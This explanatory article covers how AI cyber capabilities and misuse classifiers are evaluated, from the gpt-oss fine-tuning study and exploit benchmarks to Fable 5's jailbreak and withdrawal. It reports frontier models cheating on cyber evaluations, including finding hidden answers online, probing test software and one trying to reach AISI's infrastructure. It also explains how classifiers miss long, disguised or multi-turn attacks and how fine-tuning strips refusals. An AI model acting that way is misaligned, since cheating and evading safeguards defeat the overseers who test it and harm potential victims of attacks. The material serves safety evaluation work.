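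This result and the large gain that Wei and colleagues got from eight GPU-hours can both be right. Wei and colleagues' baseline was a single attempt, whereas OpenAI gave every model credit for 12 attempts from the start. Wei and colleagues also used an older, weaker model and got their main result on high school challenges, which OpenAI no longer reports because they are too easy to be good evidence about risk. Additions that take little compute can help a weak agent a great deal on easy tasks, while training that takes a lot of compute can add little to a model that has already been trained heavily.

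Whether to release gpt-oss also depends on what attackers could already download. The team compared its biology model with other open-weight models, but in cyber it compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, for the ICLR conference, the team concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The cyber results support this by suggesting that gpt-oss wasn't very dangerous, but they don't show whether it was better at attacks than the open-weight models already available.

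### METR's review

Before retraining gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang to criticize the method. Kang had co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. These outside reviewers received an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and had an hour to question the team.

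METR published its account of the review in October 2025. OpenAI had limited the review to advice about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry out the advice within 14 business days. METR didn't assess gpt-oss as a whole or advise on whether to release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

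METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine. METR's table shows eight adopted and one partly addressed, which may be the ninth. The changes made the cyber results easier to interpret because OpenAI stated what resources it assumed the attacker had and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of skill. OpenAI declined to run all its evaluations with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it had already partly tried something similar and expected little further gain.

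None of the urgent recommendations was about cyber alone, and two were only about biology. This is understandable because OpenAI's models were closer to the High level in biology. Still, the cyber half seems to have had less outside scrutiny than the length of the recommendation list suggests.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had set "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

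The same problem affects the cyber result. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below High. The model card describes comparing CTF scores with thresholds, but it doesn't give a score that would have counted as High. Readers can see that the cyber model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had also placed below High. They can't tell how far below High the cyber model was, or whether another ten percentage points would have changed the decision.

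### No test of a classifier

The experiment measured what an attacker could do with gpt-oss after retraining it. OpenAI didn't report testing the cyber model against a misuse classifier or account monitoring, so the results don't show whether such safeguards would have caught its attacks. Outside researchers couldn't run such a test because OpenAI kept the retrained weights private.

Leaving this out was reasonable for a decision about open weights, since such safeguards don't restrict anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer can't take the model back either. When OpenAI found problems with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it returned to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

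In the experiment, a further round of RL undid one safeguard, refusal training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards inside any model, and that developers can at best make this take more work.

The cyber model might still have been useful as a stand-in for testing the safeguards on OpenAI's closed models, but not for a much more capable future model. Even after training, it was slightly worse at professional CTFs than o3, which rarely refused such tasks anyway. OpenAI could have given a classifier a harder test by using it to safeguard o3.

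## How checking a cyber stand-in differs from checking a biology one

OpenAI could check its retrained cyber model's work more directly than its biology model's. An answer to a CTF challenge was correct if it matched the hidden string. The biology model answered written questions, and OpenAI compared its answers with experts' answers and scores. OpenAI would have needed to test people in a laboratory to learn whether the biology model's answers helped with practical work.

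### Grading answers about biology

OpenAI's four main biology tests were sets of questions, each with a score from human experts for comparison:

| Subject of the questions | Form of answer | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Short text | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts |
| Stages of creating a biological threat | Long text, graded against a rubric | About 20% |
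| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | Multiple choice | 80%, the experts' most common answers |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Short text | The 80th percentile of 12 experts |

The expert baseline differs between rows. The 54% is roughly the score of one expert who outscored four-fifths of the others, while the 80% is the score of a group whose members could correct each other's mistakes.

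For the last set, Wallace and colleagues had biologists write out procedures from their own lab work that weren't available online. The biologists then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the model had to work out the mistake. The model therefore couldn't look up the answer. Blocking websites served a similar purpose for the CTF challenges.

Scores rose most on the questions about biological threats. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three sets.

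Most of the biology model's gains came from removing refusals and from better browsing, so a developer who needs a biology stand-in might get most of the same gains by giving a helpful-only model a good search tool, but a cyber stand-in would need other improvements.

Extra attempts also work differently in the two fields. For biology, OpenAI had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, which didn't raise the score. For the CTF challenges, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. Someone with 12 candidate exploits can run them all and keep one that works, but someone with 12 explanations of a failed experiment can't tell which is right without going back to the laboratory, so a vote may be the best they can do.

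### Running the input twice

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built 1,507 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. If the photo viewer with the unchecked caption were one of these projects, a task would go like this:

1. The agent receives the vulnerable viewer's source code and a short description of the flaw. It has to make a picture that triggers it.
2. The testers build the viewer with sanitizers, which are extra checks around risky memory operations. Without them, a slightly overlong caption might overwrite some memory with no visible effect. With them, the viewer stops immediately and reports the error.
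3. The agent submits a picture, reads the viewer's output and tries again if nothing happened.
4. To score a picture, the testers open it in the vulnerable viewer, which must crash, and then in the patched viewer, which must not.

The second run shows whether the crash comes from the right bug. If a picture with a damaged color table crashes both viewers, the agent has probably found a different bug, or the patch didn't fully fix the first one. Wang and colleagues saw 759 crashes on patched programs. When they investigated, they found nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported and 18 incomplete patches, so a PoC that fails the check can be more useful to an attacker than one that passes.

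Running all 1,507 tasks cost about $3,000, or $2 each. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. At that rate, one person would need almost four years of full-time work to do them all.

The testers also got most of their ground truth from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs. It had already found the bugs, saved an input that triggered each one and checked that the patches worked. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) automated the conversion of such records into tests and produced tasks from 920 vulnerabilities. These tasks also cover finding and repairing the flaw.

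GPT-5 got the best score in the original CyberGym experiments, 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. A year later, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, called the benchmark essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the bug descriptions were too vague and that the instructions didn't make clear that only the described bug counts. It also cited Anthropic's finding that frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any bug counts. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be real crashes from the wrong bug.

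CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. A sanitizer wouldn't detect a login page that accepts the wrong password, and it wouldn't show whether an attacker could do more than crash the program.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests that next step. The agent starts with an input that triggers a vulnerability and has to turn it into an exploit that runs the agent's own code. The testers put a random string where only such code can reach it. If the agent submits the right string, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. So a model makes part of the judgment, as in the biology tests, but only after the exploit has worked.

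With standard defenses switched off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Failures are harder to interpret because some of the vulnerabilities can't lead to a working exploit. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% can. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

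### What laboratory evidence costs

In biology, someone has to do the experiments to find out whether a model's good answers make a practical difference. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

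To succeed, participants had to hand in physical samples. Two coordinators mixed the groups' samples together so that the staff measuring them wouldn't know which participants had used a language model. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Based on average attendance, all the participants together spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory for these nine successes.

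A difference of one person isn't evidence that the models made people worse. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the group without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis Hong and colleagues added afterward suggests that a novice with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. I think the models probably helped a little and probably didn't help enormously.

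Written test scores could not have shown whether models would help novices in the trial. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, and a panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. A written test measures how well a model answers an expert's question, but novices in the trial had to think of the question, notice if the answer was wrong and do the work by hand.

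Participants had trouble at each of these points. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Many never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A higher score on a written test wouldn't show whether a new model had solved any of these problems.

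The trial doesn't answer the question for later models either, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new ones while it was running. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the kind OpenAI wanted for gpt-oss, because people may get better tools and more practice. They also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

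### Thousands of trials in days

A developer testing a cyber stand-in can avoid most of this expense because the target is software, which is easy to copy. Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 minutes on each ExploitGym task. At that rate, a developer running 100 tasks at a time could finish all 898 in about 15 hours. The developer could then change the stand-in's tools or training and rerun the tasks the next day, whereas repeating the biology trial would take another summer.

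The same check can also supply the reward for training the stand-in with RL. It can run thousands of times without anyone reading the answers, as it did when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on CTF challenges. In biology, a developer could reward the model for matching an answer key, but the model might get better at that without becoming any more useful in a laboratory. Nine laboratory successes in eight weeks would be far too little feedback for RL.

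Attackers also save time, because an exploit that works on a private copy of a photo viewer may work the same day on other people's computers running the same version. Defenders may have only until attackers get a capable model without safeguards, and open-weight models can make that happen sooner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. For comparison, nearly eight months passed between the start of the biology trial and the publication of its results. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

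Execution checks could also improve tests of safeguards. A developer could put a stand-in behind a misuse classifier, run every exploit that got through and count only the ones that worked. This would keep broken code from counting as a dangerous miss, though it wouldn't show whether the person asking was an attacker or a defender. In biology, the developer would have to ask experts or another model whether the text that got through was dangerous.

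None of the studies compared here did this, so their results are only about capability. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, through the developers' trusted-access programs. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and OpenAI reported no classifier test for either retrained version of gpt-oss.

### Leaked solutions and false successes

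A crash or a captured string doesn't show testers how the agent got that result. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of the center's old test logs for cheating. In 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, the set of 40 CTF challenges, the model solved the task by finding the hidden string or a walkthrough online. CAISI attributes three of these solutions to GPT-5 and one to o3.

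False successes were more common on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about breaking into web applications. In 4.8% of attempts, the model passed by crashing the server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Both percentages are lower bounds and are shares of all attempts, not of successes. If a model solved the task as intended in 10% of attempts and passed this way in another 4.8%, about a third of its apparent successes would be false.

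A flawed check can do more harm to a stand-in than produce a misleading score. If the developer uses the check as a reward, it may train the model to crash servers. A model trained this way will produce crude crashes when the developer puts it behind a classifier, while the future model it stands in for might produce careful exploits. The classifier's block rate on the stand-in would then be poor evidence of its block rate on the future model.

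A model may also have seen solutions in its training data, which logs wouldn't show. Wang and colleagues checked for this in CyberGym by comparing vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the end of each model's training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, which could easily be chance with only 142 newer tasks. These results make heavy memorization unlikely but don't rule out a little.

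Every model examined for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. Some searched the internet for solutions or probed the evaluation software for the answer, and one tried to get into AISI's own infrastructure from outside. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts has inflated its published results. To catch cheating, it relies on people to read the transcripts with help from a monitoring model. Asking the models about their cheating was no substitute, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

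A model can also fail tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15, but Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 might have refused some tasks or given up early. In the biology tests, gpt-oss scored zero on questions it wouldn't answer, but those refusals were easy to see.

### From a working exploit to a successful attack

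An attacker whose exploit works in a test still has to reach the real target, get past its other defenses and avoid being noticed. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that turning standard defenses back on substantially reduced the number of working exploits, though some still succeeded.

Cyber ranges test more of these steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step attack on an emulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

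In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how much defenders change an AI attacker's results. They ran the attacker against several emulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that could fix weaknesses and respond to intrusions. Its success rate ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders, depending on the network, and from 0% to 55% with them. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive setup cut the share of hidden strings the attacker captured from 100% to 0%. On another network, modeled on a company's, the attacker still got into some machines, but 45% fewer than without defenders, and it took about three times as long.

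These numbers probably show how much a well-prepared defender helps better than they show how much a typical security team would. Some authors also work for CYBER RANGES, which sells such exercises and supplied some of the networks. Still, the drop is large enough that a score from an undefended range shouldn't replace one from a defended range.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar gap within one model's results. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on small, well-defined tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On real software and devices with no planted flaws, it solved 86 of 226 challenges. One success was an exploit for a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Against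 an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

The model did much worse at evasion than at exploitation, with an average success rate of 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. Its successes also didn't extend to fully hardened targets. A developer who chose a stand-in by its exploit scores could therefore get one that closely matches a future model's code but poorly matches its behavior on a monitored network.

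## How misuse classifiers work and how a stand-in is run against them, January to July 2026

To test a safeguard, a developer needs both a realistic stand-in and a safeguard to run it against. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed account of one kind of safeguard, probes trained to recognize cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a similar system and reported how often the system had flagged the underlying model's attempts to write exploits.

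### What a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on both the token and the surrounding text, so "shell" produces different activations in a recipe for mussels than in a question about taking over a server. Kramár and colleagues took the activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini and trained small classifiers to turn them into a single score for each prompt. If the score is above a threshold, Google can block the prompt or take another precaution.

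The simplest design is a linear probe. It gives each token a score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, then averages the scores over the prompt:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ to xₙ are their lists of activations, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low.

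The probe adds very little computation because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need to read and judge the prompt.

### Why long prompts are hard

Averaging token scores fails when a short harmful request sits inside a long prompt. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 10 each, and the attacker adds a million tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as for the code alone. In Kramár and colleagues' test of long prompts containing attacks, the averaging probe missed 99% of them.

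A probe could instead use only the highest-scoring tokens. One version of this design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. In a prompt that long, some token is likely to score high by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a prompt of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of doing so.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages the scores of ten neighboring tokens at a time, giving some tokens more weight than others, and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and keeps code elsewhere in the prompt from diluting the score. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, even though the team had trained it only on short prompts. Another probe did about as well after training on long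 prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for so many tokens didn't fit in the chips' fast memory.

### Attacks and near misses

Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by having Gemini recall public code related to a request. They then placed the request before or after that code or, in some attacks, between two parts of it. Harmful and harmless prompts got the same sort of padding, so a probe couldn't do well just by flagging long prompts.

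Security experts chose and labeled the short attacks. They also chose harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how intruders got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. For longer exchanges, the team generated conversations that start innocently and become openly malicious, along with others on similar topics that never do.

In the hardest test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each short attack. A disguise can make a request harmless to answer, so an automatic grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful. A helpful-only model is useful for this step, and Kramár and colleagues credit a helpful-only version of Gemini in their acknowledgments.

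| Error | Averaging probe | Highest-scoring tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses disguised attacks | 47.6% | 3.9% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

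The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught the most attacks, but it would be unusable on long prompts. Because attacks are so rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the thresholds. If a million short requests included 100 attacks, the selected probe's error rates mean it would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless requests, so just over 1% of its flags would be correct.

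A second stage can correct many of these mistakes. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranking could change on another test, but the saving is clear. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination can match or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

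These percentages don't measure how often a probe would stop a working attack. The team studied only prompts and left monitoring outputs to later work. It also didn't test whether a probe could flag a session partway through, which matters most when a model spends hours on an attack after a single request.

### The classifiers on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage classifier much like Google's. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier. Anthropic combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. It weighted the training data toward long tasks involving tool use because it considers these the route to widespread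 abuse.

On most of Anthropic's services, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). The figure includes correct flags, so false alarms must affect fewer than 5% of sessions overall. They could still affect a much larger share of a security team's sessions, because its work looks more like an attack than most people's.

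After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one machine to another | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
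| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, studying for a security certificate | Allow |

Work on the photo viewer from earlier could fall into any of the four categories. Adding the missing length check is benign once the maintainers know about the bug. Finding the bug is low-risk if other models can find it too, while writing an exploit for it is high-risk. Using the picture to install spyware on strangers' computers is prohibited.

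The blocked part of the low-risk category belongs to what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. If the classifiers rate a request as less harmful than it is, the request may still fall within the margin and be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms as a result.

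The margin also affects how testers should count failures. Someone who gets Fable 5 to scan a public website may have bypassed the classifier without gaining anything Anthropic considers dangerous. A test that counts this the same as a finished exploit would make the safeguard look worse than it is.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants to block "high-uplift" finding, meaning the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It allows the rest because defenders need it. But the request to check the photo viewer's code looks the same whether the worst bug in it is obvious or one that experts have missed for twenty years. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't distinguish these cases, and one that reads outputs may do so only after the model has described the bug.

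To test this rule, a developer would have to give the same code to the stand-in and to other available models, then label a bug high-uplift if only the stand-in found it. The labels would go out of date as other models improved. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it may look for vulnerabilities in source code. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do the same.

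### Running a stand-in against a classifier

A developer who wants to know whether such classifiers would hold against a more capable model could run a stand-in against them as follows:

1. Choose tasks covering the attacks that the classifier should block, plus ordinary security and coding work that it should allow.
2. Let the stand-in attempt the tasks in an isolated environment with no classifier, and record each session in full, including commands and their results.
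3. Apply an execution check to the harmful tasks and keep the sessions in which the attack worked.
4. Replay those sessions through the classifier in their original order, noting when it first flags each one. A flag counts as a block only if it comes before the stand-in has produced what the attacker needs.
5. Count the successful attacks that the classifier missed, then replay the harmless sessions at the same threshold and count the false alarms.

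The last count is essential, since a classifier that blocks everything would pass the rest of the test.

The result for the harmful tasks depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of harmful tasks that the stand-in completes and b the share of those successful sessions that the classifier blocks. Then:

harmful success that gets through = s(1 − b)

The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves:

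| | Tasks completed (s) | Successful sessions blocked (b) | Harmful success that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stand-in | 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| Stronger stand-in, same block rate | 40% | 95% | 2% |
| Stronger stand-in, lower block rate | 40% | 85% | 6% |

The classifier's block rate is the same in the first two rows, but eight times as many attacks succeed in the second because the model completes eight times as many. If the block rate also falls by ten percentage points, 24 times as many succeed as in the first row.

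A weak stand-in also gives the developer a less precise estimate of the classifier's miss rate. Out of 200 tasks, the stand-in in the first row would complete 10. If the classifier blocked all 10 sessions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The stronger stand-in would complete 80 tasks, and if the classifier blocked all 80, the upper limit would fall to about 4%. These limits are calculated as if the sessions were independent, so they are too low if many of the tasks are similar.

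The formula describes one attempt per task, so an attacker who can retry will get more attacks through. At the rates in the second row, though, the classifier would block 19 working attacks for every one it missed. Those blocks would give the developer many chances to notice the attacker and close the account, so a full test should combine the classifier with account monitoring.

Replaying recorded sessions takes few resources and is repeatable, but unlike a live test, it doesn't let a person or another model change approach after a block. It therefore measures the block rate for attackers who aren't trying to get around the classifier, and the rate for determined attackers will probably be lower.

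Testing a probe takes one more step because a probe works on the activations of the model it was trained for. The developer has to feed the stand-in's recorded text through that model and apply the probe to the resulting activations. This tests the probe only on the current model, so the developer will still have to test the retrained probe on the future one.

### Would a stronger model be harder to block?

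As models improve, b is likely to fall. A weak model may spend a hundred steps on an exploit, trying commands that fail and explaining what it is attempting. Each step gives the classifier another chance to flag the session. A stronger model might need ten steps and write little besides code. It might also divide the work into parts that look like ordinary programming, or succeed with a vaguer request from the user.

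Kramár and colleagues' results give this some support. Their selected probe missed 9% of short attacks but 26% of those that developed over a conversation, and Flash also did worse on the conversations. These conversations became openly malicious by the end, so an attack that never becomes openly malicious would presumably be even harder to catch.

On the other hand, a finished exploit has to do certain things whoever writes it, and some of them may be easy to recognize. A strong model's working code may look more like an attack than a weak model's broken code. The developer can also train the classifier on a stronger model's sessions or use a stronger model as the classifier. The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get past Fable 5's classifiers on a ransomware task and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern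 once enough pieces of the attack had appeared.

So b could move in either direction. A developer could find out which by running several models of increasing skill on the same tasks with the same classifier. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't report such a comparison, although the testing it does report is close to a stand-in run in other ways.

### What Anthropic measured

The nearest result comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.4 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt, and it achieved full code execution on more than half the vulnerabilities.

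Those figures measure capability. Anthropic also reports a result for blocking: Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. The total matches five attempts per vulnerability in each of the benchmark's two versions, one of which prompts the model to continue if it stops early.

At most three sessions, or 0.7%, can therefore have been successful attacks that escaped the classifiers altogether, whatever s and b were. Anthropic doesn't say whether those three succeeded, so b is uncertain. If 200 sessions had succeeded, for example, b would be between 98.5% and 100%.

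This assumes that the other flags came in time. They came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, but a few could have come much later, and Anthropic doesn't say how many milestones the model had reached at each flag. The average also suggests that the opening request often wasn't enough to trigger the classifiers. A future model might finish some exploits in only 20 turns, before the point at which Mythos 5's sessions were typically flagged.

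The test also used the model that the safeguards were built to protect, and that model did not try to hide what it was doing. The result is good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers recognize Mythos 5's exploit work. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5's successor, which is what a developer would want a stand-in to help assess.

Anthropic used a stand-in to look for ways around the safeguards. Many outside testers worked on a modified Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, with the same kind of classifiers in front of it. A public competition used the same second-stage classifier and a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8's activations. Participants made about 100,000 attempts. They found two ways to complete a single task but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all kinds of attack. They couldn't automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after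 a block, and real attackers might do both.

As with the release of Opus 4.7, an attack could fail because of the weaker model's limits instead of the safeguards. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, which kept s high in the formula so that most failures would be due to blocking. However, these tasks don't include exploits that only a Mythos-class model could write, and b might be different for those.

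Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a task, and it could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their standard safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. The 5% corresponds to s(1 − b) for an attacker who adapts. Anthropic doesn't give Fable 5's score on these tasks with the classifiers off. If that score were 90%, the classifiers would have blocked about 94% of what would otherwise have succeeded.

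In another internal test, where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks, according to The Hacker News. The Decoder reports its success rate as zero. The gap between zero and 5% roughly indicates how much an adaptive attacker can gain, though the two tests may have used different tasks.

Testers with more time got further. Within a few hours, AISI found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an approach it had developed on an earlier version and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite the Fable 5 safeguards. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took shouldn't be used to compare Fable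 5's safeguards with those on other models.

When Fable 5 is blocked, the attacker can also still get help from Opus 4.8, which takes over. On a test of Firefox exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If the classifiers caught every session at the start and Opus 4.8 had no safeguards, the attacker would still succeed almost 9% of the time. Opus 4.8 does have safeguards, so the real figure should be lower. A developer that reroutes requests should add the second model's rate of successful attacks to s(1 − b).

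### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic understood that someone had reported a way around the model's safeguards.

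The report came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

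Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Its comparison is strong evidence that these results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's word about whether the same method could have produced something worse. The US government's CAISI tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

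The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites reports that the White House also worried about unauthorized people gaining access to restricted models. The article criticizes the order for keeping good tools from defenders when they could be fixing vulnerabilities ahead of attackers.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

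The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied and trained a classifier to recognize, so it isn't an estimate of b. Estimating b requires a range of successful attacks that the developer didn't use in training, and false alarms need to be counted again after each update.

### How serious is a bypass?

Anthropic and the government had disagreed over whether this bypass was serious enough to justify a withdrawal, and no common standard existed for judging severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published after Fable 5's return proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

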